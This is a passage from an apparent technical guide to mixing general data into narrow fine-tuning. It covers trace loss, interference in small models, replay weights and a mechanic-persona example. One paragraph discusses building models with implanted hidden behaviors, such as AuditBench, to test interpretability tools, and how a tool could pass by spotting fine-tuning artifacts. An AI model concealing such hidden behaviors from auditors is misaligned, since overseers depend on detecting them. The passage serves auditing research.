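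Llama 3.2 1B, the model that lost its traces at 9%, also learned the false facts less well. The drop was much smaller in the other two models, which came from the Qwen and Gemma families. Since target training was constant, the web text must have interfered with learning, and a one-billion-parameter model may have been more sensitive to it. This is the clearest case here of general data weakening the target behavior.

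The finding matters most to people who build models with known hidden behaviors, such as those in AuditBench, to test interpretability tools. These tools are used to infer what a model has learned by examining its internals. If narrow fine-tuning biases a model towards the fine-tuning subject on every text, a tool may pass the test by detecting that bias and then fail on a model trained in the usual way. Minder and colleagues found little or no such bias after broad chat training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the target behavior, but caution that narrow training may leave other artifacts that mixing doesn't remove.

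Builders who follow this advice should measure the behavior again after mixing, both in ordinary conversation and on prompts that resemble the target data. Otherwise they may blame a tool for missing a behavior that the general data had weakened or confined to a few contexts. Half of AuditBench's training conversations began with ordinary prompts. These conversations may have reduced such traces in its models, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't vary that half, so they couldn't show its effect.

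The team wants some of the mechanic's traits to appear in every conversation. In a conversation about soup, he should still be blunt but shouldn't bring up gearboxes. Web text and neutral replies work against both tendencies. In-character answers on many subjects work only against the habit of bringing up gearboxes, which is another reason to write the general replies in his voice.

### Getting the strength back

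When a mixture has weakened the target behavior, the team should first check how many passes the model made over the target data. If general examples replaced some of the mechanic's, the obvious remedy is to restore the missing passes. Adding more passes beyond that may be safe, since the small models in Kotha and Liang's experiments could repeat the target data up to 64 times before the loss on new target text began to rise. Those models were trained on domain text, though, and a model learning a persona might start repeating the mechanic's favorite phrases much sooner.

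Extra passes also give the model more time to forget. With every mixture Thinking Machines tried, the IFEval score declined during fine-tuning and recovered only slightly as the learning rate fell near the end. A team that adds passes should add general replies in proportion to the extra target steps and rerun the general tests, since the results from the shorter run no longer apply.

If the persona is still weak after the model has had enough practice, the team can next try a lower replay weight. Shi and colleagues' fact-learning experiments directly support this, since their lowest nonzero weight, 0.25, already gave almost all of the protection against forgetting. The team can lower the weight without removing any general replies, so French and Python keep the same coverage.

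Neither remedy addresses narrowing, because more practice on car conversations strengthens the persona mainly where it is already strong. The team also needs target conversations on more subjects and in more styles, so that the persona no longer depends on the subject. This recommendation is an inference from the fish recipes and the activation traces. Dubiński and colleagues didn't vary the range of subjects in the harmful data, and Minder and colleagues broadened their training sets with unrelated text rather than more varied target examples.

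The mechanic team could test this with little extra work. It would replace 500 of the 2,000 car conversations with 500 in which the mechanic talks about cooking, taxes, travel and other subjects, and keep the general replies and the number of passes the same. It would train the original and new versions with three seeds each, then compare them on subjects that appear in neither, such as gardening or music. If the new version's mechanic voice is stronger on those subjects and about as strong on cars, the 500 new conversations have helped the persona carry over to more subjects, and the team can decide whether to write more.
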